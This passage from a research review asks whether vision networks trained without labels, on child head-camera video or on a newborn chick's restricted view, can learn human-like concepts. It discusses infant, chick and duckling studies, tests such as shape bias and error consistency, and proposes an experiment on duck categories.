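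Captions seem to help more with fine distinctions. *TALON* (2026) describes a program that sorts new pictures into known and newly discovered categories. On collections of very different objects, it was about as accurate with DINO as with CLIP. On car models, its accuracy was 60.4% with CLIP and 42.9% with DINO, and on dishes of food it was 61.2% with CLIP and 44.5% with DINO. Captions often mention the make of a car or the name of a dish, which would explain the difference, but it may also be because DINO was trained only on ImageNet.

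### Can a program discover species of birds?

Category discovery tests fine distinctions more directly than THINGS does. In the usual test with CUB, the program gets about 1,500 labelled photographs of 100 bird species and about 4,500 unlabelled photographs of all 200. It has to pick out the unlabelled photographs that show the 100 known species and sort the rest into new groups. Researchers then match the groups to species in whatever way gives the highest accuracy.

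Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery*, started with a DINO network trained without labels and adjusted its last layer. This pulled photographs in the same group towards a shared point, with the points for different groups equally far apart. They compared their method with earlier ones, including the 2022 method by Sagar Vaze and colleagues, who introduced the task of generalized category discovery.

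| Method | Number of species | Accuracy on known species | Accuracy on new species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues | Given | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| Han and colleagues | Given | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| Han and colleagues | Estimated | 72.1% | 69.4% |

Placing about seven in ten photographs of unnamed species in the right group is impressive, since many of the species differ only in small details. But the program also learns from the labels for the other 100 species that it should group birds by species rather than by pose, background or a broader kind such as gulls. The four-bird example of category utility had no such labels, so grouping by colour could score highest.

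Using labels in more of the training doesn't always help. When Han and colleagues left them out of one of the two parts of training that used them, accuracy on known species fell from 76.8% to 71.3%, but accuracy on new species rose from 73.8% to 77.8%. Using the labels in both parts seems to have tuned the representation to details that separate the known species, making it less accurate on new ones.

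The task is much harder when new species arrive in stages. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) starts with a network that classifies its first set of CUB species with 90% accuracy, then introduces more species over five stages. Accuracy on the new species was 44.4% in the first stage and 39.4% in the last. Accuracy on the earlier species fell from 87.3% to 78.3% over the same stages. People also meet new kinds of bird a few at a time, so this test is closer to the conditions in which they learn.

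## What can be learned from the experience of an infant or a newly hatched bird?

People move their eyes about three times a second, so a child who is awake for ten hours a day gets roughly 80 million glimpses in two years. DINOv3 trained on 1.7 billion photographs, about twenty times as many, and people had chosen what to photograph. Its success therefore doesn't show that ordinary experience is enough for learning useful features. To test whether it is, researchers have trained networks on what infants and newly hatched chicks see.

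### Video from children's heads

Most of this work uses two collections of head-camera video. SAYCam follows three children, S, A and Y, from about 6 to 32 months of age, with up to two hours of recording a week. BabyView is newer and has more than 860 hours of video from over 30 children, with clearer sound and a taller field of view. Both are small samples of a childhood. The 194 hours of video from S amount to about 19 days of waking life, and all of BabyView to about three months.

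*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reported that networks trained without labels on 150 to 200 hours of one child's video learned features that let a linear probe tell apart common things in that child's surroundings. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) made a broader comparison of DINO networks trained on different datasets. They tested the networks on nine tasks, such as classifying photographs and outlining objects, and expressed each score as a percentage of the score from training on all of ImageNet.

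| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| All three children | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |

The video from S contains about 3.5 million frames at the rate the researchers used, but it was no more useful for training than a tenth of ImageNet, or about 130,000 photographs. Adding the other two children's video barely helped. More hours in the same few homes may be less useful than more variety, although the scores differed so much between tasks that small gaps in the table mean little.

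The network trained on S also formed broad categories without labels. It placed kinds of bird near one another, and likewise kinds of dog, vehicle and musical instrument, many of which S had probably never seen. Its closest matches for a picture of an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, while an untrained network matched pictures mainly by colour. However, the trained network attended more to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner must see objects against many backgrounds to separate them from their surroundings.

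Orhan and Lake use "without strong inductive biases" to mean that they built in nothing specific to objects, people or places. Their networks still had two general biases, which were to build complex features from simpler ones and to process all parts of an image in the same way. A masked autoencoder, which depends less than DINO on its designers' choice of views, did worst of the three training methods they tried.

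*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) reports a similar gap on 26 kinds of thing from S's recordings. A linear probe was right 73.3% of the time with a DINO network and 58.8% with a masked autoencoder for video. The researchers also hid the parts of the picture that fall on the eyes' blind spots or outside central vision, instead of random patches. This made the task more like human vision, but accuracy was about the same, at 57.3%.

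### Do words help?

The best-known head-camera result depended on words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from S and transcripts of what adults said to the child. The network learned as CLIP does, by matching each utterance with a frame from the same moment. It was then tested on choosing which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.3% accuracy for a network trained this way, compared with 25% for guessing. A network can therefore link some words to objects using one child's experience. But the adults' words also gave the network hints about which frames belonged together, so we can't tell from this result what it could have learned from the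 video alone.

Networks trained on the video alone do at least as well on tests of vision. Jiang and colleagues used a linear probe on the visual features of the network trained with words, and the probe classified 24 kinds of thing with 60.2% accuracy. The DINO network, which had the same architecture and learned from the same child's video without words, scored 73.3%, though the two tests were not identical.

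In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They first trained a network without words on about 4 million frames from BabyView, and a linear probe on its features classified 52.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Continuing the training with transcripts of the speech lowered the accuracy to 47.5% with one method and 29.0% with another. A network trained on a similar number of selected photographs reached 71.9%, so at this scale the choice of images made a difference of 19 percentage points.

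One reason the words didn't help is that adults seldom describe what a child is looking at. Unlike "look at the duck", "don't put that in your mouth" would not be a useful caption. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each utterance fitted its frame, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. The difference between the two sets of scores, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.916 for photographs with captions, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.012 for BabyView. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analysed 325 hours of BabyView speech from 19 children, also found that what children hear seldom matches what they see.

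Lin and colleagues then tested whether two networks trained on BabyView had learned words and grammar. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on captioned photographs, and widely used models scored between 79% and 93%.

These results look much worse than the 57.3% on four choices, but the tests were different. The four-choice test used frames from the child's own recordings, so a network could do well by recognising that child's ball. Lin and colleagues used computer-generated pictures and included rare words. They didn't give the test to children, so the gap between networks and children is inferred from other studies, in which infants of 6 to 12 months look towards a picture of a named object even if they have never seen that particular object. Their networks were also given only single frames, whereas a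 child can follow a parent's gaze or remember an object that was in view a moment ago.

### Can a network learn from one viewing?

A child experiences each day once and in order, whereas Vong and colleagues shuffled their data and went through it up to 400 times. In 2025, Jeffrey Bowers argued that such differences undermine any conclusion about how children learn. Jiang and colleagues responded with BabyCL, a program that receives the recordings of S once, in chronological order.

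Training the original kind of network in this way lowered its accuracy on the four-choice test from 57.3% to 27.5%, barely above chance. Letting it revisit stored examples raised the score to 36.4%. BabyCL reached 43.4% with the same number of training steps. It divides the video into events of about three minutes, learns similar representations for frames from the same event, and learns to match words with frames.

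BabyCL partly answers the objection, but its video memory can hold the equivalent of 60% of the whole recording. When the researchers reduced this to 12%, accuracy fell from 45.0% in their best run to 38.5%, only one point above the simpler replay method in that comparison. Children may also replay their experiences, perhaps during sleep, but nobody thinks they store more than half of what they see frame by frame.

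The order of the data made much less difference for a network that learned to predict motion. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of BabyView video. Another network, trained on 132 hours from one child, did about as well on most tests. It also did about as well when it went through the video once in order of the child's age, with shuffling only within periods of five minutes to a day.

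### Finding objects by imagining them move

The network of Aw and colleagues receives one complete frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, recorded less than half a second later. It has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the few visible patches mainly to work out how things have moved.

After training, the researchers could find objects without labels by asking the network to predict an imaginary movement. To find a toy duck, for instance, a program would:

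1. take a single frame and shift one patch of the duck slightly;
2. have the network predict the rest of the picture after this shift;
3. mark every part that moves along with the patch.

If the network has learned that a duck moves as one piece, it will predict that the head and tail move too while the bath stays still. On a test of finding objects, this method did about as well as some programs trained on outlines drawn by people, though not as well as the strongest one. Using a similar method, the network correctly identified which of two points was farther away over 90% of the time.

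The network also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to a stacked object when a hand moves the one below it. The test was fairly easy to pass because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was, and because the network was given information about where the hand would go. The test didn't cover whether the network treats hidden objects as still existing.

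Aw and colleagues didn't compare the network with children. They assumed people would get nearly everything right and used programs trained with labels in their place. They also say their work does not address how children learn named categories. Their network can pick out a duck as an object, but the study gives no evidence that it groups ducks together.

The result still bears on how much must be built in. "Moves together with this patch" is a very useful predicate for picking out objects, and the network learned how to evaluate it from ordinary video. But researchers chose the predicate when they wrote the procedure that shifts a patch and looks for movement. They also designed the training to emphasise motion, and performance dropped substantially when they hid equal shares of both frames instead. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied a few such procedures, leaving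 infants to learn the rest. Infants would then inherit less than the systems of core knowledge that Spelke proposes, but more than a general ability to learn.

### Many views of a few objects

Children's experience may also have a helpful structure that a count of images does not show. In a diary study, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis recorded everything her one-year-old son saw and heard called "duck". Three objects dominated: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. She worried that he could not learn the general category from so few examples.

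In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) found that such experience is typical. They counted how often each individual cup, spoon, chair and so on appeared in head-camera pictures from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. On average, the most common object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the three most common accounted for 78%. The views varied a great deal, since the same cup might be upright, upside down or half hidden, but they formed linked clusters of similar pictures.

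To test whether this pattern helps, the researchers trained three small networks on pictures of animal faces or computer-drawn objects. Some training sets had many views of a few individuals and few views of the others, while the rest sampled all the individuals equally, with the same total number of pictures. The uneven sets gave better results on new individuals for all three networks and both kinds of picture, by an estimated 3.8 percentage points.

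This is a small advantage, but most researchers would have expected the uneven sets to do worse. One explanation is that a learner who knows how one cup changes with viewpoint and lighting also knows something about how other cups will change. Contrastive learning relies on a similar idea when it matches altered copies of one photograph. However, Ramirez and colleagues trained their networks with category labels, so we don't know whether the same pattern would help a network trained without them. They also haven't yet tested it on infants. They argue that when children learn faster than our theories predict, the reason may be their experience and not only innate biases.

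### What do infants know before they know words?

Infants can't say what they have learned, but they tend to look longer at things that are new to them. In 1993, Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed infants of three and four months a series of photographs of cats, then a new cat next to a dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they had grouped the cats together. Infants who had first seen dogs did not look longer at a cat.

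Denis Mareschal and colleagues later reproduced this asymmetry with a small autoencoder, which learned from measurements of the animals such as leg length and the distance between the ears. The dogs varied more than the cats, and most cats fell within the range of the dogs, so a cat was not surprising after a series of dogs. When the researchers chose pictures in which the cats varied more, the asymmetry in infants reversed. Infants can therefore form a category within minutes from the statistics of a few pictures, without hearing a word. But the researchers chose the autoencoder's measurements, so the model doesn't explain how infants come to notice legs and ears.

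Other distinctions appear gradually in infants' looking times. According to *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, infants can distinguish faces from objects between 4 and 10 months. Brain imaging suggests that some categories are present before they affect where infants look. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants while they looked at pictures of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees, food and rubber ducks. They obtained usable data from 101 infants at about two months and 44 at about nine months.

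The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures. In the lower part of the visual brain, which adults use to recognise things, different pictures of the same kind of object produced similar patterns even at two months. This remained true after the researchers allowed for colour, size, elongation and compactness. The division between animate and inanimate things correlated weakly with the brain patterns at two months (0.20) and more strongly at nine months (0.55) and in adults (0.66).

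Rubber ducks produced activity similar to that for animals at every age, so O'Doherty and colleagues counted them as animate. The "animate" category in this part of the brain thus depends on looking like an animal rather than being alive. The choice of pictures may also have slightly exaggerated how well the infants' brain activity distinguished categories, because the researchers chose pictures that produced clearly different activity in adults.

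A network trained on photographs matched the infants' brain activity better than an untrained one did, whether or not it had learned from labels. Features like those in an infant's brain can therefore be learned without labels, but this doesn't show that infants learned them. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds have blurred vision and have seen little. They suggest that evolution provides a rough ability to distinguish categories, which experience refines. But even at five waking hours a day, a two-month-old would have had 300 hours of experience, more than all the video from S. Scans of newborns would help settle the question.

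### Children and a network learn the same categories

By school age, children have strong preferences about which features define a category. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network that learned the same invented categories. Each category depended on shape, pattern or size. The children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For some pairs, the experimenter said which objects belonged to the category (which were "modis", for example). For the rest, she only said, "Look at these!" The children then picked out the modis from 12 new objects.

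In easy versions of the task, pairs with different labels differed only in the feature that mattered, while in hard versions they also differed in other ways. With only one of the six pairs labeled, the average scores were as follows.

| Feature that defines the category | Children, easy | Network, easy | Children, hard | Network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
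| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The children found shape easy and size difficult, while the reverse was true of the network. Labelling all six pairs raised the network's score for shape in the easy version to 0.80, but it made no reliable difference to the children's performance overall. In the hard version, the network's score for shape was 0.60 with one label or six. So more labels didn't always make up for a bias unsuited to the category.

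The scores are not fully comparable. The children's score was the share of the six true members that they identified, whereas the network's score counted its answers for both members and non-members. The network was also told whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. The children were not told this, yet they did better on shape.

The experiment doesn't show where the children's preference for shape came from. Five-year-olds have heard thousands of nouns for things that share a shape, such as "cup" and "ball", and may have learned from them that shape matters. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks acquired a preference for shape from only three or four examples. Their own network had no such experience before it was compared with children who had years of it.

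### Chicks that have seen only one object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with an infant. Chicks can walk on their first day and soon imprint on (become attached to) the first conspicuous object they see. In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only object was an image on a screen. For a week, each chick saw one object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chick could choose between this object, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object even when they saw it from new angles.

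Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave networks the same restricted experience. They built virtual copies of the chambers, recorded 10,000 images from the position of a moving chick, and trained networks on these images without labels. They then tested whether a linear probe could tell the two objects apart from viewpoints it hadn't been trained on. Average scores for the five training methods ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, where chance was 50%. A network can therefore learn features that work across viewpoints without seeing thousands of kinds of object.

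Part of this success came from the design of the networks. Before training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network scored 76.1%. Contrastive training raised the smaller network to 88.9% but improved the larger one by only 4.2 points. Pandey and colleagues conclude that built-in structure and learning can partly replace each other. The larger network achieved most of its accuracy on this task without training, so success alone is weak evidence of learning.

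The chicks' task was also harder in one respect, because they had seen only one object from one range of viewpoints, while the linear probe received labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges. When the probe had labels from only one range, the networks did worse but still better than chance. The chicks didn't need labels because imprinting gave them a reason to approach the familiar object. A network has no such preference, so people have to train a probe to use its features.

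The studies differ somewhat on what experience chicks need. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that chicks must see objects move slowly and smoothly. They also found that networks that learned by linking views close together in time succeeded and failed at similar viewpoints to the chicks. But *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* reports that many chicks could recognise an object from new angles after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. Smooth motion may therefore help chicks but not be essential for all of them.

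Chicks seem to need to see objects with surfaces in order to learn to recognise them. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a solid-looking object learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of the object did not. What a chick's visual system can learn therefore depends on getting the sort of input that evolution prepared it for.

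### Ducklings and the idea of "same"

Recognising one object from several angles requires features of that object, but some predicates describe a relation between two objects. In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported in *Science* that ducklings can imprint on such a relation. Newly hatched ducklings followed a pair of moving objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. The ducklings then chose between two new pairs. For instance, a duckling that had followed two spheres might choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair made up of a cube and a longer block. About two thirds of the ducklings preferred the pair with the relation they had imprinted on.

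The ducklings had no labels, no rewards and only one pair to learn from. They could not have learned from that pair that "same" mattered more than "round", so if the finding is right, they must have hatched ready to notice the relation. This is a strong example of an inductive bias that supplies an abstract predicate almost at once.

Two comments in *Science* in 2017 disputed the finding, one on the grounds that a more robust statistical analysis casts doubt on it. Even if the preference is real, the ducklings may not have the logical predicate same(x, y). A pair of spheres and a pair of pyramids both have little variety, so a duckling that only sensed the amount of variety in a pair would make the same choices. Sensing variety would need much less built-in structure than a general ability to compare any two things.

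## Which tests would tell a human-like concept from a useful set of features?

A duckling that only senses variety can pass a test meant for the concept "same". Similarly, a network that has only a useful set of features can pass many tests for the concept of a duck. To design better tests, we need some idea of what a concept contains besides features.

### Concepts as theories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin thought that a concept also includes an explanation of how its features fit together. A list of features might record that ducks have webbed feet and oily feathers and live near water. Someone with even a rough theory of ducks knows that webbed feet push against water and that oil keeps feathers dry, so it makes sense for one animal to have both. In another of their examples, a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. We conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness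 would explain what he did, even though few people would list "jumps into pools" as an attribute of drunks.

Psychologists call this view the theory-theory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* reviews the evidence for it. In one set of experiments, people learned about an example in which one cause produced two effects. They then saw two more examples, one with the same cause but different effects and one with the same effects but a different cause. Most people grouped the original with the example that shared its cause, even though the other example shared more of its features.

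The best-known evidence comes from experiments Frank Keil published in 1989. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a child about doctors who shave a raccoon, dye its fur black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sack of smelly stuff inside it. The child sees a picture of the result, says whether it is a skunk or a raccoon, and explains why. Two people score the explanation from 1 ("it's stinky and stripy like a skunk, so it's a skunk") to 3 ("it's still a raccoon").

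Five-year-olds mostly said that the raccoon had become a skunk or could not decide. Seven-year-olds were more resistant, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that an operation could not change an animal's kind. Answers about artefacts showed no such trend. When the doctors turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed it was now a bird feeder. In a related experiment, Keil described an animal that looked and acted like a horse but turned out to have the insides, parents and babies of a cow. Five-year-olds called it a horse, but adults were nearly certain it was a cow.

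*To Be or Not to Be* (2026) suggests that children look beyond appearances earlier than this. It reports that by age four they rely more on internal than external properties to classify natural things. The findings may be compatible, because the doctors in Keil's story also put something inside the raccoon. Keil found that costumes and temporary surface changes were less likely than internal changes to change five-year-olds' minds.

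Adults are less consistent than Keil's results suggest. In 1989 Lance Rips told people about a bird-like creature that came to look and act like an insect after exposure to toxic waste, but still had bird-like offspring. On average, they rated it as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, noticed that the average likelihood rating was close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that people disagreed. In similar experiments, they found systematic differences between individuals. Most people went by appearance and behaviour alone when they weren't told about the offspring, and few consistently treated the creature as a bird even when they were.

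A test of human-like concepts has to compare a network's answers with the range of answers that people give, rather than assume that believing in a hidden essence is the human answer.

### Could richer features do the same work?

A defender of features could reply that Keil's children were using features too, and that the list only needs to include ancestry, insides and behaviour. Suppose a child gives one point each to the stripe, the smell and the black fur as signs of a skunk, and one point to raccoon parents as a sign of a raccoon. The child will call the animal a skunk, by three points to one. If the child later learns to give parentage five points, the answer changes to raccoon, by five to three. On this account, a change in weights explains the change in children's answers without any need for a theory.

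Hampton and colleagues favour a view between the two, in which people give more weight to properties that cause other properties. Earlier work has also derived structured knowledge from features alone. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, by Jain, Lake and Gureckis, describes a 2003 network model that reproduced several facts about human knowledge, including how concepts become organised into a hierarchy. One of the model's known limitations concerned its features, and Jain and colleagues tried to make it work from raw pixels instead.

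The reply shows that a list of features can reproduce the answers, but it doesn't explain the weights, such as why parentage matters for a raccoon and not for a coffeepot. We can also use a theory to predict the effects of changes that nobody has seen. To predict whether a raccoon with a dyed stripe will have striped babies, we need to know how stripes, smell and skunk parents are causally related, because their correlations in nature alone don't tell us.

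A network trained on video might learn some of this, since video shows people getting dressed, fences being painted and dogs getting wet without becoming different things. Photographs can't test whether it has, because most adults shown only the final picture of the raccoon would also say "skunk". A fair test would use two video clips that end with nearly the same picture, one of a real skunk and one of a raccoon that someone has dyed on camera. If the network represents the two endings identically, its representation doesn't reflect the animal's history.

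Most existing tests check only whether a network uses the same visual evidence as people, makes the same mistakes, or generalises in the same way.

### Shape against texture

Cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

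shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 96% for adults and 88% for children aged four to six. Most networks score between 20% and 40%, whether or not they learned with labels.

Lu and colleagues raised these scores by imitating how eyesight develops. They began training with blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, then gradually made them clearer. On 1.5 million pictures, this raised a network's shape bias from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. At the 70% setting, the network also became slightly more accurate. Contrast mattered most. Gradually increasing it alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone. These networks learned from category labels, but two methods that use no labels showed the same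 pattern. Most of the results come from a single training run per network, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test has serious faults. In some pictures one of the cues is barely visible, as when elephant skin hides the outline of a keyboard. People's agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for a new set of pictures that Kim and colleagues made. The shape bias score also doesn't show how much a network recognises, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Finally, the usual scoring considers only a short list of categories. Convolutional networks named the shape correctly in 20% of the pictures under this scoring, but in only 4% when they could choose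 from all the categories they knew.

Visual anagrams test shape recognition without setting shape against texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a program to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so a list of the patches without their arrangement is not enough. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries.

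| Network | What people supplied in training | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Captions | 78% |
| DINOv2 | No labels or captions | 61% |
| Vision transformer | Category labels | 24% |

The DINOv2 result is strong evidence that a network can learn without labels to use the arrangement of parts, although it still needs a classifier trained with labels to name the animals. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch exchange information only with nearby patches, DINOv2's score fell sharply. Blocking the nearby patches made little difference. The table doesn't isolate the effect of labels, though, because DINOv2 was also more accurate than the labelled network on ordinary photographs (84% against 76% on ImageNet). Training networks to ignore texture raised their shape bias but hardly changed their anagram scores, so a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network uses the arrangement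 of parts.

Networks trained without labels also do well at dividing a picture into objects. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, found that transformers trained with the DINO method matched people's groupings best. Training a network that had learned from labels to copy the similarities between image patches in a self-supervised network also made it more human-like.

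All these tests concern the visual evidence for a category. They would detect a network that recognises ducks by feather texture alone, but a network could pass them and still treat a duck as no longer a duck once it walks onto land.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

If two observers are equally accurate but fail on different pictures, they are probably using different evidence. Error consistency measures this by comparing how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

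κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a network each classify the same 100 pictures of birds and get 80 right. If their errors are independent, we expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, an agreement of 0.68. If 12 of each one's 20 errors are on the same pictures, they agree on 84 pictures, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

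*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on pictures with artificial distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes. The best models matched or beat the best people in accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they failed on the same pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors and found that no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. The models with the most consistently human-like errors had learned from both pictures and text. Neither comparison isolates networks trained without labels or captions. The web-trained models in *LAION-C* were then trained further on ImageNet labels, and Xu and colleagues grouped their models mainly by design.

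Xu and colleagues also found that whether convolutional networks or transformers made more human-like errors depended on how hard the distortion was for people. They ranked distortions by how much each one reduced people's accuracy, instead of by the amount of blur or noise. At 11 of the 65 settings, people did no better than chance, so agreement with them there would mean little.

A model and a person may also make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to concepts. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from pictures makes models behave more like people. Blurring a picture can't give a network a new concept, so part of the usual gap in behavior must come from differences in what networks and people can see.

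Error consistency also doesn't account for which wrong answer each observer gives. It treats calling a coot a duck, an understandable mistake, the same as calling it a tractor. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same category. This measure is more useful for testing concepts because it shows what an observer thinks a thing resembles.

### Learning from a few examples

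Vapnik's 600-example challenge measures how many labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Few-example tests of vision networks usually work the same way, with perhaps one or five pictures per category. Such tests can also help separate the effects of different kinds of training. For example, *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) uses few-example classification, among other measures, to compare networks such as DINO with networks trained only to match pictures with captions.

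Accuracy doesn't measure how a learner decides what a new word covers. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum used pictures to teach people invented words. After seeing one Dalmatian labeled with a word, people often extended it to other dogs, but after seeing three, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

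Xu and Tenenbaum explained this with probabilities. If a word covers N things and the teacher picks n examples at random, the probability of getting those particular examples is (1/N)ⁿ. Suppose a collection contains 40 ducks, 10 of which are mallards. One mallard example is four times as probable if the word means "mallard" as if it means "duck", and three mallard examples are 4³, or 64, times as probable. A learner who initially thinks "duck" is ten times as likely as "mallard" will still prefer "duck" after one example but will prefer "mallard" after three.

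A simple classifier that averages the examples and accepts anything close enough to the average would probably not narrow the category this way, because the average of three mallards is still much like one mallard. It could be very accurate and still generalise quite differently from a person. A better test would therefore vary which examples are given as well as how many.

### Extending a fact to other things

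People use concepts to infer properties they can't see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which children saw a leaf, an insect shaped like a leaf and a small black insect. The experimenter called both insects "bugs", mentioned a property of one of the two things that looked alike, and asked about the third. By 30 months, children extended the property based on the shared name instead of appearance. A single word was enough to override similarity, but a network trained only on pictures would have no way to use that word.

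Four-year-olds who learned that people have an organ called a spleen tended to think that dogs and bees have one too, but those who learned that dogs or bees have one rarely concluded that people do. A fixed distance between representations can't explain this difference by itself, because the distance from a person to a dog is the same in both directions.

The inference also depends on the property. In *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning* (1994), Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found that people extended facts about anatomy to hawks more readily from chickens, which are also birds, than from tigers. They extended facts about behaviour more readily from tigers, which hunt as hawks do. The answer to Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", therefore differs between anatomy and behaviour.

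Researchers could give a vision network a version of this test by using examples instead of words. They could invent one property that mallards and farmyard ducks share but coots lack, and another that mallards and coots share but farmyard ducks lack. After a few examples of each, a network with a human-like concept should extend the first property to ducks in general and the second to other birds on the pond. People also know, before seeing any examples, that "spleen" names the sort of property that whole kinds of animals share, and this version doesn't test that knowledge.

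### Consistency across close variants

Someone who can count the mugs in a picture can usually still count them if their colour changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether leading language models are reliable in this sense. It used 136 families of easy questions, and most of the questions included pictures. Each family had four versions of a question that differed in details such as names or layout, and 18 models answered every version six times.

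The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Among the top 12 models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others, and most questions with any failures had them in just one version. The models therefore usually had the ability a question required but did not apply it every time.

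People and models also found different types of question difficult. Across the 19 types, the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. The contrast is partly due to how the test was built, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

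People also saw only one version of each question, so we don't know how consistent they are. On the final questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a person would get all four versions of a question right only 68% of the time (0.908⁴). People may well do better than that, but to claim that models are less consistent than people, we would need to measure both.

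These models learned from vast amounts of text, so we can't infer from their scores what networks can learn from unlabelled pictures. But the method would work just as well for a network trained on video, and it would show if the network recognised a duck facing left but not the same duck facing right.

### A proposed duck experiment

The following experiment is this report's own proposal, and its thresholds are judgement calls. It would combine the tests above and apply them to networks whose experience nobody had selected. As in the controlled rearing of chicks, researchers would know what the learner had experienced, but on a much larger scale.

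The network would train on silent video recorded at random times and places in one region, including homes, streets, farms and parks. Nobody would choose clips or point the cameras at anything interesting. A separate team would count the ducks in a sample of the video, because it would be unfair to fail a network that had hardly seen a duck.

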